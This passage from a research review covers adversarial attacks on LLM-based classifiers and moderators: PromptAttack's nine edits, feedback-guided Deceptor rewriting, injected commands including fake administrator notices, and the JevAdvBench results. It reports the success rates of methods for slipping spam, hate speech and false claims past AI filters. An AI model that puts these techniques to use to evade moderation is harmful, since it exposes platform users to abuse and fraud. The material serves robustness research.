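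BERTScore relies on embeddings, lists of numbers with which a language model represents each word in its context. For every word in one text, it finds the most similar word in the other. If the original has l words with embeddings v_i, and the rewrite has l̃ words with embeddings ṽ_j, then

$$p = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_j v_i^{\top}\tilde{v}_j, \qquad q = \frac{1}{\tilde{l}}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde{l}}\max_i v_i^{\top}\tilde{v}_j, \qquad h_{\text{bert}} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

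p falls when the rewrite loses something from the original, and q falls when the rewrite adds something. The full review has 16 words, so adding a smiley changes about 6% of it, well under the 15% limit for character and word edits. Suppose each original word has a similarity of 0.99 to its copy, and the smiley has a similarity of 0.6 to its best match. Then p is 0.99, q is about 0.97, and the score is about 0.98. This is above the 0.933 threshold for film reviews, so the smiley passes.

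That threshold is the average BERTScore of AdvGLUE's own examples for the task, which ranges from 0.924 to 0.938 across tasks. The three sentence-level rules have no limit on changed words, and BERTScore is the only check. It can miss a reversal of meaning because it averages over words, so changing one word in a long sentence lowers the score only slightly.

Two additions make the attack stronger. The few-shot version adds five examples of the editing rule to the guidance, each with an original sentence, an arrow and the edited sentence. The ensemble version applies each of the nine rules to every sample. If several of the results fool the target, it keeps the one with the highest BERTScore, and if none does, the attack fails.

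PromptAttack uses the target's answers only in this last step. It generates nine separate rewrites and checks them, but GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the results of earlier rewrites, so the attack isn't an adaptive search.

### How often it worked in 2023

Xu and colleagues used six test sets from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. One contains the film reviews, one asks whether two questions are duplicates, three ask whether one text follows from another, and one asks whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives the ASR for each set in percent after filtering, averaged over four styles of instruction. AdvGLUE's examples did not go through the filter because its makers had already screened them.

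| Target model | Test data | AdvGLUE | Nine edits | Nine edits with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Film reviews | 33.0 | 56.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | All six sets | 25.5 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Film reviews | 47.8 | 66.8 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | All six sets | 37.6 | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Film reviews | 47.2 | 70.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | All six sets | 40.8 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

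PromptAttack had a higher attack success rate than AdvGLUE on every model, and both attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 than against Llama 2. Film reviews raise the average success rate against GPT-3.5. On the other five datasets, the mean rate with examples was 43%, and the examples raised it by only 3 points, compared with 19 on film reviews.

Simple defenses did little to stop the attacks. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before answering raised the attack success rate on film reviews from 77.0% to 85.7% for one style of instruction. Rejecting texts that a language model finds improbable lowered the average rate only from 48.3% to 47.7%. This small effect is unsurprising because a language model wrote the texts.

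The Llama 2 averages combine very different results. When the 7B model had to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the attack without examples succeeded 5 to 7% of the time if the classification prompt contained no worked examples, and 83 to 88% if it did. Xu and colleagues guess that worked examples confuse a small model. The low rates may also be due to the model giving the same answer to almost every question. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but its ASR is zero because no edit can change its answer.

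### What the nine tries contribute

The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, of each rule when used alone against GPT-3.5, with five examples in the guidance.

| Edit | Film reviews | Other five sets | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Change letters | 18.9 | 16.1 | 16.6 |
| Add characters at the end | 5.5 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| Replace with synonyms | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
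| Delete words | 6.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Insert neutral words | 33.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Add a handle | 25.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Paraphrase | 39.2 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Change the syntax | 48.9 | 10.6 | 17.0 |

The rule that produced the smiley worked on only 5.5% of film reviews, although Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that a simple emoji can easily mislead GPT-3.5. Changing one or two letters worked best on five of the six datasets. The paper's conclusion that sentence-level edits are the strongest holds only because of the sixth, the film reviews.

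Replacing words with synonyms was the least effective method, although word replacement had been the most harmful attack on instructions in PromptRobust. TextFooler searches for both the word to replace and its replacement, whereas GPT-3.5 chose both in a single attempt.

As in the version without examples, the rules often worked on the same samples. Independent successes would have given a combined rate of

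$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{9}(1-p_i) \approx 0.70$$

where p_i is the average success rate of rule i. Complete overlap would have given no more than the best single rule's 17%, and the observed 48.3% lies between the two. The nine success rates add up to 113%, so each sample suffered about 1.1 successful edits on average. Those successes fell on only 48% of the samples, which means that a vulnerable sample usually gave way to two or three different edits, while about half of the samples withstood all nine. Most of the remaining samples are probably clear cases, for which a tenth edit of the same sort would add little.

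The number of tries also complicates the comparison with AdvGLUE. A single PromptAttack edit succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, about half as often as an AdvGLUE example, even though AdvGLUE was built by attacking BERT. But PromptAttack's edits had to pass a filter set at AdvGLUE's average score, which a good part of AdvGLUE would fail. When Xu and colleagues required a BERTScore of at least 0.95 from both on the question-and-sentence task, PromptAttack still had an ASR of almost 48%, while AdvGLUE's fell below 10%. PromptAttack's advantage therefore seems real for edits that stay very close to the original, but much of it depends on having nine chances.

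More attempts also raise the chance of a random error. The experiments used GPT-3.5's default settings, which allow the model to give different answers to the same request. If the model had a 2% chance of misclassifying an unaltered review each time, submitting that review nine times would produce at least one error 17% of the time. Xu and colleagues report no control with nine unaltered copies, so it is unclear how much of the 48.3% an attacker could have obtained by resubmitting the original review.

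### How much depends on the attacker model

PromptAttack uses the same model as attacker and target, so a low success rate can mean that the model is hard to fool or that it writes poor attacks. Llama 2 7B clearly wrote poor attacks. Its attack success rate fell from 50.8% to 40.1% when the guidance included examples. It copied the format of the examples, returning the original sentence, an arrow and a second version instead of just an edited sentence. For a review complaining that "too much of the humor falls flat", it returned the complaint, an arrow, and a sentence in which the humor "resonates deeply".

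Xu and colleagues report that these outputs always had this form and that the filter easily removed them. But 40% of the attacks still succeeded after filtering, so if the arrow was always there, many of the doubled sentences must have passed the filter.

For both models, the attacker's skill mattered mainly for producing edits that could pass the filter. Adding examples barely changed the unfiltered ASR, which went from 59.9% to 59.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 71.7% to 72.6% for Llama 2 7B. The examples helped GPT-3.5 keep its rewrites close enough to the original to pass the filter, but fewer of Llama 2 7B's successes passed.

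Levy and colleagues found the same kind of improvement between two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version changed the right answer or made it unclear in 18.3% of the passages it edited, while the June version did so in only 5.5%. The June version was still about as easy to mislead with its own edits as the March version.

Testing the same texts on several models can separate the attacker's effect from the target's. Xu and colleagues did this with texts from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They used the better version of the method for each attacker and again counted a success if any of the nine rewrites worked. The table gives the ASR in percent.

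| Attacker model | Against GPT-3.5 | Against Llama 2 7B | Against Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.3 | 64.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

GPT-3.5's texts succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often against every target. They fooled Llama 2 7B more often than its own texts did, so the writer's skill mattered more here than any insight a model may have into its own weaknesses. The choice of target mattered at least as much, since the same GPT-3.5 texts succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74% on Llama 2 13B.

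The larger Llama 2 model (13B) was more vulnerable than the smaller one (7B) in every test set when each supposedly attacked itself. A larger model might also be a better attacker, which could explain the gap. However, the published self-attack rates for the 13B model without examples are identical, to two decimals on all six sets, to the rates for texts that the 7B model wrote. One set of figures may be a copy of the other, so the 13B model may not have written its own attacks in that comparison. GPT-3.5's texts provide a cleaner test. With these, the 13B model was much more vulnerable on only two tasks, duplicate questions (63% against 40% for the 7B model) and matching sentences to questions (85% against 55%). The two models were within 3 points of each other on the other four sets.

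Later work also suggests that an attacker can be good at pushing a classifier toward one label and poor at pushing it toward the other. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared people with Llama 3.3, which they had found to be a stronger attacker than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 under the same prompt. Both rewrote personal stories to mislead a small model trained to tell true accounts from invented ones, and had up to ten attempts with feedback. Llama 3.3 made invented stories pass as true 90.6% of the time, but made true stories look invented only 4.2% of the time. People succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions.

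People fooled the target in the direction where Llama 3.3 failed, so it was clearly possible. An average over both directions would have hidden Llama 3.3's failure, because it and the human participants both succeeded on roughly half of all stories. Xu and colleagues do not break down PromptAttack's results by direction, but nine of the ten altered film reviews they print go from negative to positive. LLMs may be better at making a text sound more positive or more truthful than at doing the reverse.

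Other comparisons find smaller or less orderly differences between attackers. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tried several LLMs as the rewriter in their attack. The best LLM differed from task to task, and the gaps were small. Their method uses the target's probabilities to search through the proposed changes, which may make up for a weaker LLM.

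Sultana and colleagues argue that success depends heavily on the attacker's ability to generate text. Yet in their experiments, GPT-4o fooled Llama 3 70B less often than Llama 3 fooled itself. On toxic comments, the attack success rate was 53% with GPT-4o as the attacker and 86% with Llama 3. GPT-4o also replaced Llama 3 as the more reliable judge of whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning. A strict judge lowers the success rate even if the writing improves, so these rates don't measure the attacker's skill alone.

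### How much comes from adapting to the target

The transfer results allow a rough check on the original argument against fixed test sets. Without worked examples in the guidance, GPT-3.5's own texts fooled it 42.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% for texts that the weaker Llama 2 7B wrote by the same method and 25.5% for AdvGLUE. The gap of about 4 points between the first two includes both GPT-3.5's better writing and any benefit from using the target as its own attacker. Most of PromptAttack's lead over AdvGLUE therefore doesn't require the target to have written the text, provided the attacker can try nine rewrites and keep one that works.

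Access to the target's answers can affect how well an attack works. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checking systems that use LLMs to compare a political claim with evidence from the web. When GPT-4o rewrote each claim up to ten times using the same prompt each time, it fooled the systems 14.6%, 20.1% and 35.9% of the time. Older attacks such as TextFooler need probabilities that these systems don't return, so the researchers used a separate RoBERTa model to generate those attacks' texts, which succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. GPT-4o could test its rewrites on the real target, but it also rewrote whole sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

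A second version of the attack used the target's answers to plan the next attempt. After each failure, another copy of GPT-4o revised the rewriting instructions, which raised the three success rates by 4 to 10 points, to 20.0%, 30.4% and 40.3%. Repeated rewriting from a fixed prompt thus accounted for most of the successes, as it had in PromptAttack. But Bethany and colleagues did not have people check the successful rewrites. A reworded claim can also succeed by making the web search return worse evidence, without misleading the LLM that judges it.

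## The view that unguided rewording fails on newer models

In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues reported that when they repeated PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any dataset. They suggest that newer models generalise better, so small edits no longer mislead them, and that PromptAttack edits texts without regard to why the model gave its answer. Their own attacks, which use the model's answers to guide the next rewrite, fooled the same two models on 25 to 100% of texts. Guidance also helped in other experiments from 2025 and 2026, but their results suggest that an attacker free to rewrite the whole text can succeed fairly often without it.

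### Three successes in about 1,300 texts

The retest used text that a website or mail provider would want to block: 100 spam text messages, 300 spam messages from a second collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments, and 100 political claims that fact-checkers had rated "Pants on Fire". Each model attacked itself with the strongest version of PromptAttack, which tries nine edits per text and includes worked examples in its guidance.

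The highest rate, 1.15%, represents one false claim out of the 87 that GPT-4o had classified correctly. GPT-4o also missed one spam text, and Llama-3-70B missed one hateful tweet. Judging by their accuracy before the attack, the models had classified about 1,300 texts correctly, so the attack succeeded on three of them, or 0.2%.

In 2023, PromptAttack fooled GPT-3.5 on 59.2% of texts, or 48.3% after a filter removed rewrites that strayed too far from the original. Sultana and colleagues switched the filters off to give the attack its best chance, so their result should be compared with the 59.2%, which makes the fall even larger.

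Such a low rate also means that the models' answers hardly varied at random. If each of the nine attempts had carried even a 0.1% chance of a random error, about 12 texts would have been misclassified at least once. The models must have assigned these labels very high probability, which may be due as much to the texts as to the models.

### Different texts and a single direction of attack

Sultana and colleagues chose severe cases because the models classify them more accurately and they should be harder to disguise. Before the attack, GPT-4o correctly labeled 99% of the spam texts and all of the toxic comments. The 2023 tests used film reviews and pairs of sentences, where the label often depends on one or two words, but a spam message usually has several signs of spam. One message in the retest announces important news from a company and ends "Call FREEPHONE 0800 542 0578 now!" Changing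 two letters in it leaves the phone number and the urgency in place.

The false claims are a partial exception. Llama-3-70B recognised only 69% of them as false, so some of its correct answers were probably borderline, yet PromptAttack changed none. But the classifier's input included details that the attack did not change, including the speaker's party and record of earlier false statements.

The retest also covered only one direction, from a harmful label to a harmless one. This probably didn't weaken the attack by itself, since Llama 3.3 did much better in the equivalent direction in the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues.

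But some of PromptAttack's edits are poorly suited to this direction. Typos, stray characters and meaningless handles are common in real spam, so adding them may confirm the correct label. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) include an instruction to treat grammatical irregularities as a sign of phishing. A typo would make a classifier that followed this instruction more likely to label a phishing email correctly.

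Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails once each in polished business language, without feedback. Of 189 rewritten emails, 4.2% fooled GPT-4o, 12.7% fooled Claude Sonnet 4 and none fooled Grok-3. One rewrite that removed a known sign of phishing worked better against GPT-4o than the nine edits in the PromptAttack retest, which mostly ignored such signs, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ.

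Grok-3 resisted the attacks best and Claude Sonnet 4 least, but Grok-3 also raised the most false alarms. On ordinary English emails, it wrongly flagged 24.1% of legitimate messages, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier that flagged everything would never let a harmful text through. Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts, so their results don't show how much of the models' resistance came from a tendency to flag. That tendency can't explain all of it, because their own attacks got many of the same texts through.

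### Could the attacker have refused?

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B might also have refused to rewrite spam and hate speech. Sultana and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how they handled refusals. If they passed a reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" to the classifier in place of the spam message, the classifier would probably have called it harmless, and with the filters off, the attack would have counted as a success. The attack success rates were close to zero, so this can't have happened often. If the researchers put the original text back instead, each refusal would have counted as a failed attempt.

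Even then, the models would have had to refuse almost everything. If an attacker refused to touch a third of the texts and succeeded on 48% of the rest, its success rate would still be 32%. Studies of similar requests mostly find fewer refusals than that:

- *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to remove the hate from hateful text.
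- In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B refused fewer than 1% of requests to edit social media posts, though only some of the posts were offensive.
- Hasan and colleagues lost 11 of 200 phishing emails to refusals and corrupted output together, so GPT-4o refused at most 5.5%.

GPT-4o may refuse more often when the text is toxic. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) found that it declined to rewrite toxic comments more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. PromptAttack's request is also more openly deceptive than a request to clean up a comment, because it asks for a text with the same meaning but the opposite label. Still, GPT-4o agreed to rewrite nearly all of the hateful tweets in Sultana and colleagues' attacks. Refusals may have prevented a few successful attacks, but they are a poor explanation for a fall in successes from about half of all texts to almost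 none.

### Two attacks that use feedback

Static Deceptor, the simpler of the two new attacks, gives an attacker model the text without specifying what to change. The target model then classifies the rewrite, and another LLM scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the label stays the same or the similarity is too low, the attacker model receives feedback on which test the rewrite failed and rewrites the text again, for up to eight rounds.

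Dynamic Deceptor adds two steps before each rewrite. First, an LLM suggests why the target chose its label, for instance because a message sounds urgent and promises something free. Then it turns this reason into advice for rewriting that particular text. The same LLM also writes the new version, with a different prompt for each step. The suggested reason is a plausible guess, since the attack does not inspect the target's internals. With GPT-4o, the dynamic attack cost about 7 cents per text and the static one 1.5 cents.

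The table gives the ASR in percent. The last column is for an injected command.

| Target model | Texts | PromptAttack | Static Deceptor | Dynamic Deceptor | Injected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spam texts | 1.0 | 25.3 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Other spam | 0.0 | 44.1 | 47.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Hateful tweets | 0.0 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
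| GPT-4o | False claims | 1.2 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Spam texts | 0.0 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | Other spam | 0.0 | 75.4 | 61.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | Hateful tweets | 1.1 | 89.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Toxic comments | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | False claims | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The number of attempts can't explain the difference, because PromptAttack had nine tries and the Deceptors had eight. Knowing why the model gave its answer doesn't seem to be the main factor either. Dynamic Deceptor has a separate step for finding the reason, unlike Static Deceptor, but on GPT-4o it clearly did better only on spam texts, by 26 points. The other four differences were 5 points or less. Sultana and colleagues report two results for the dynamic attack at the same similarity threshold, and those differ by a similar amount (75% and 69% on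 toxic comments, 65% and 60% on false claims).

On Llama-3-70B, the static attack even did better on both kinds of spam. Many of those rewrites were only fragments of the original message, but Llama-3-70B, which was also the judge, had accepted them as similar.

Giving a capable attacker an explicit reason may add little because it can work out the reason alone. Most people could identify what makes a message look like spam, and so can GPT-4o. Feedback wasn't essential either, since Sultana and colleagues note that a good share of the attacks succeeded before any feedback round.

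The Deceptors also made larger changes. GPT-4o's rewrites in the dynamic attack had average BERTScores of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the dataset, while PromptAttack's filter in 2023 required at least 0.924. The two papers may have calculated the score differently, but the typical Deceptor rewrite would probably have failed that filter. Some rewrites succeeded because they were milder than the original. One turned a spam text into a polite notice about changes to the customer's billing, with a phone number to call.

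Two of PromptAttack's nine rules, paraphrasing and changing the syntax, could also have produced large changes once the filters were off. They still failed, probably because a faithful paraphrase of a spam message is still recognisable as spam. The Deceptors' attacker, by contrast, could remove or disguise whatever looked suspicious. Its successful rewrites also fooled small classifiers not used in the attack 68 to 100% of the time. If feedback had mainly uncovered quirks of GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, fewer of the rewrites would have worked on such different models. The rewrites more likely removed signs that most classifiers rely on.

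### Guidance tested on the same model

Measuring the value of guidance alone requires holding the target and the kind of edit fixed. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) came close in *Confidence Elicitation*. They reran PromptAttack's word-substitution rule on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared it with three attacks that also replace words but choose the replacements by search. They applied an automatic similarity check throughout. Two of the search attacks, the older TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, use only the label the target returns. The third, which is new, also prompts the target to rate its confidence from "Lowest" to "Highest" and converts the replies into a number.

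These are the success rates, in percent, on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Feedback that guides the search | Film reviews | News topics | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack, word substitution | None | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| TextHoaxer | Label | 8.4 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| SSPAttack | Label | 9.7 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| Confidence-guided attack | Label and stated confidence | 19.7 | 30.7 | 45.7 |

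One film review shows why the stated confidence helps. The original praises "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and the classifier gave "negative" a score of 0.13. Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the score to 0.33. The label was still correct, so an attack without feedback would have treated the edit as a failure. The guided attack kept the edit and then changed "look" to "heed", which raised the score to 0.78 and turned the label negative. However, "a blithely serious heed" is unnatural English, so the guided attack's success rates include some edits that a reader would notice.

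These results are the best evidence for the guidance explanation, because the model stays the same and even the label alone raises the success rate several times over. They are weaker evidence that newer models resist unguided edits better. In the 2023 experiments by Xu and colleagues, word substitution fooled GPT-3.5 on only 1.4% of film reviews without worked examples in the guidance, and on 6.4% with them. The 2.2% for Llama-3-8B is about the same. Word substitution was weak from the start, and PromptAttack's high rates in 2023 came from other edits and from combining all nine.

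Guidance makes less difference when the attacker is allowed to rewrite whole sentences, as in the attack on fact-checking systems by Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026). *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same success rates, so the two papers appear to describe the same experiment.

The 2025 paper also tests a version that changed the attacker's instructions based on only the latest failure. This raised success rates on the three LLM-based systems by about 4 to 5 points compared with a fixed prompt. Using all earlier failures added another 5 points for one system but only 1 or 2 for the others.

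The unguided rates are more surprising. Unguided rewriting succeeded on 15 to 36% of claims, while PromptAttack succeeded on about 1% at best in its retest, even though the claims came from the same fact-checking website and the systems used models of roughly the same age, including GPT-4o mini. Part of the gap may exist because rewording also affected the web search. Even so, the results suggest that some unguided rewording still works on newer models. The failure in the retest was specific to PromptAttack's edits on clearly harmful texts.

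### Injected commands and the ranking of instructions

Sultana and colleagues also tried CombinedAttack, a 2024 prompt injection method. It adds a fake answer to the original task and then a command to give a different answer. The attack worked on 38 to 100% of texts with Llama-3-70B but on no more than 5.8% with GPT-4o.

They attribute this difference to training. An LLM application usually has a system prompt written by the developer and a user message, which here contains the text to classify. They say OpenAI trained GPT-4o to prioritize the system prompt, while Llama-3-70B treats both as one stream of text, so a later command can override an earlier one.

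Another of their results fits this explanation. When they prompted Llama-3-70B to say whether a text contained an injected command, it detected every successful injection and raised no false alarms. Yet it followed those commands when its task was to classify the text. This looks more like a failure to rank instructions than a failure to notice them.

But ranking doesn't explain everything. Llama-3-70B followed every command added to a hateful tweet but fewer than half of those added to toxic comments, although its training was the same in both cases. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training, and no experiment compares versions of one model with and without it.

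A classifier may also treat the injected command itself as evidence that the text is malicious. Hasan and colleagues added six kinds of injected command to the phishing emails that GPT-4o had already polished. The share that got past Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 12.7% to 2.9%, and the share that got past GPT-4o from 4.2% to 1.1%. Legitimate emails seldom contain claims that they are safe, so the commands probably made the phishing easier to detect. Low success rates for injection on spam and phishing may therefore reflect good classification as well as the ranking of instructions.

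Whatever the cause of GPT-4o's resistance, a persistent attacker can weaken it. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), guided search raised the success rate of injected commands on GPT-4o from 23% to 75%.

### Newer models and better guidance have not been separated

Because GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both came out in the spring of 2024, comparing attacks on them can show that the Deceptors work better than PromptAttack, but not that PromptAttack fails because models have improved. Sultana and colleagues did not test PromptAttack on GPT-3.5 with the same spam, tweets and claims. If it failed there too, the choice of texts would explain most of the fall in its success rate since 2023. If it succeeded on 40% of them, the fall would be due to the newer models. They also did not run the Deceptors on GPT-3.5, which would show whether guidance helps more against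 newer models or works equally well on old and new ones.

They changed the target once while keeping GPT-4o as both attacker and judge. The dynamic attack then fooled Llama-3-70B on 62% of texts, averaged over the five datasets, and GPT-4o itself on 67%. So Llama-3-70B's higher rates in the table, where it was also the attacker and judge, don't show that it was the easier target.

More recent models have not become immune to guided rewriting. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderators of Chinese social media and shopping sites. They sorted about 5,000 harmful posts into 229 groups with similar content and looked for one rewriting strategy per group. Over twelve rounds, an LLM proposed changes to the strategy, and the program kept a change only if it raised the group's score:

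$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\, c_i$$

Here n is the number of posts in the group, b is 1 if the moderator lets the rewritten post through and 0 if not, and c is another LLM's rating of how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. A rewrite that gets through by losing its harmful meaning therefore adds little or nothing.

After twelve rounds, 73% of the rewrites got past GPT-5.5 with their meaning still recognisable. Rates across the seven large models ranged from 73% to 89%. GPT-5.5's rate varied from 47% for abusive posts to 98% for gambling and fraud.

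These percentages reflect more than the effect of feedback. People had already got all of the original posts past a platform's moderation, using tricks such as words that sound alike or characters split in two. Jian and colleagues count every rewritten post that gets through, even if the model would have passed the original, so some of the 73% may be posts that GPT-5.5 would have missed without any rewriting.

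## Whether added arguments and commands work better than rewording

The attacks that failed on newer models in 2025 mostly reworded a text without changing its content. An attacker can also add text that argues for a wrong answer or commands the model to give it. Hu and colleagues compared these approaches on Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. Rewording changed 13.4% of Jev's correct decisions, added context and arguments changed 67.5%, and commands changed 76.6%. So prompt-based attacks are not weak as a class. But the strength of commands varies greatly, and in another test of the same model they succeeded less than 4% of the time.

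### Models that return a decision instead of text

A typed decision model such as Jev reads a text, called the state, and returns a probability for each permitted answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to older methods that classify a text by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to a few label words. The newer models let the program define different options in each request and ask many questions about the same text at once.

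Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, suggests spam detection as a typical use and describes Jev's three kinds of question. A yes-or-no question returns the probability that a statement is true. A choice question returns a probability for each option, and a score question returns a point on a scale whose levels the developer has described. Hu and colleagues count a yes-or-no answer as correct if its probability is on the right side of one half, and a choice as correct if the most probable option is the right one. For a score question with correct level y, they use the average level σ, weighted by the probability p_k of each level k:

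$$\sigma = \sum_k k\,p_k, \qquad \text{correct if } |\sigma - y| \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the right level is 2, and the model gives level 2 a probability of 0.7 and level 0 a probability of 0.3. The average level is 1.4, which counts as wrong even though the right level is still the most probable. This may be why misspellings changed 36.7% of decisions on score questions, compared with 20 to 23% on the other two kinds.

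TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, says that the model is not an LLM but has not published its architecture or training data. Other developers soon built similar models, many of them on ordinary open language models. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 of these similar models. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) reports that Microsoft released a commercial rival in October. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), recommends Jev for screening other models' inputs and outputs, and claims that it gives similar answers to similar inputs.

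### Twelve attacks on the same questions

JevAdvBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. Its twelve attacks fall into four families of three. The first rewords the state, the second adds context or an argument, the third adds a command, and the fourth reorders or alters the options or the evidence. For most attacks, the LLM DeepSeek Flash proposes the edits with access to the correct answer. For arguments and commands, it also receives a specific wrong answer to target.

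Hu and colleagues attacked only decisions that Jev got right. They sent each attacked question three times and counted the attack as a success if at least two of the answers were wrong. Jev gave 4 wrong answers to 2,388 unaltered questions, a noise floor of 0.17%.

That floor is low partly because the reference label for 586 of the 862 questions is the answer that Jev itself had given consistently over ten runs, so Jev was likely to repeat it. Using Jev's answers as labels also raises its accuracy before the attack. It probably introduced few wrong labels, since three LLM agents that had not seen Jev's answers agreed with 584 of the 591 labels that originally came from Jev. Hu and colleagues corrected five of the other seven.

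LLM reviewers then removed edits that had changed the correct answer, leaving 5,586 of 7,802. The table gives each method's attack success rate (ASR) in percent and the median number of queries per successful search.

| Family | Change | ASR on Jev | Queries | ASR on eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Misspellings | 24.1 | 578 | 7–13 |
| Rewording | Synonyms | 9.1 | 109 | 3–10 |
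| Rewording | Paraphrase of one passage | 8.0 | 18 | 5–14 |
| Context and argument | Irrelevant background | 67.4 | 24 | 48–87 |
| Context and argument | Someone's opinion | 57.5 | 24 | 54–91 |
| Context and argument | Flawed argument | 77.2 | 24 | 55–96 |
| Command | Direct command | 92.0 | 24 | 53–90 |
| Command | Notice from a fake administrator | 86.1 | 24 | 44–88 |
| Command | Command inside a wrong option | 21.1 | 20 | 13–64 |
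| Structure | Options reordered | 2.4 | 24 | 0–5 |
| Structure | Evidence reordered | 72.0 | 107 | 6–50 |
| Structure | Near-miss options added | 8.3 | 8 | 17–84 |

Across all twelve methods, the attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8%, but the second figure excludes questions that Jev got wrong before any attack. On matching questions, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 53.9%. If the edits that the reviewers removed had counted as failed attacks, the overall success rate would have been 32.3%.

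The overall rate depends on the mix of methods, so the rates for each family are more informative. The three command methods average 76.6%, but the weakest lowers that average. It places its command in the description of a wrong option, which an outsider can seldom edit. The other two together changed about 89% of decisions. The structural family averages 7.4%. Its 72.0% rate for reordered evidence comes from only 25 questions, with a 95% interval of 33% to 100%.

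Replacing words with synonyms worked poorly against Jev, even though the search had access to Jev's probabilities and could make up to 256 queries per question. Feedback had made word substitution several times more effective on Llama-3-8B. JevAdvBench did not test the freer rewriting that succeeded against GPT-4o in 2025, where the attacker model could soften a whole message or drop its most suspicious part. The low success rates therefore apply to rewording that stays close to the original.

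### One customer's question under attack

One state in the benchmark is a customer's question, "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" Jev has to choose whether a complete, direct answer must provide a limit, balance, location or refund. It correctly chose "limit", with a confidence of 1.00.

Rewording had no effect. Jev gave the same answer with the same confidence when the message became "Per day, how many disposable virtual cards is it possible for me to make?" The search for a harmful misspelling produced only an extra space at the start of the message. Reordering the options made no difference either.

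Added context did change the answer. Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of 0.85 to 0.89 after the addition of a remark about a friend at an online bank whose app shows the customer's balance in real time. Adding a claim that everybody had already settled on "balance" also worked, but with a confidence of only 0.35 to 0.47.

The flawed argument was that the answer must be a number, the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, and so the direct answer is the balance. Jev chose "balance" with 0.96 to 0.97 confidence. The right option is still "limit", because the customer wants to know how many cards they can make. But the argument relies on a claim about the bank's rules that Jev could not check.

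The direct command, written as a "task clarification", gave new criteria for a complete answer and told the model to focus on the account balance. Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of 1.00. A notice from a supposed maintainer of the benchmark led to the same answer with a confidence of about 0.6. A command in the description of the "balance" option failed.

Many services act automatically on a confident answer and send the rest to a person. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, such a service would act on the model's answer in the flawed-argument case but send the claimed-consensus case to a person. Hu and colleagues applied this threshold to the choice and score questions that Jev had originally answered correctly and confidently. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. For flawed arguments, 81.6% of the answers that stayed above it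 were wrong, compared with 0.9% for synonyms.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the overall error rate among accepted answers to 7.9%, but the service could then handle only 37.7% of the attacked requests automatically.

### How much the search contributes

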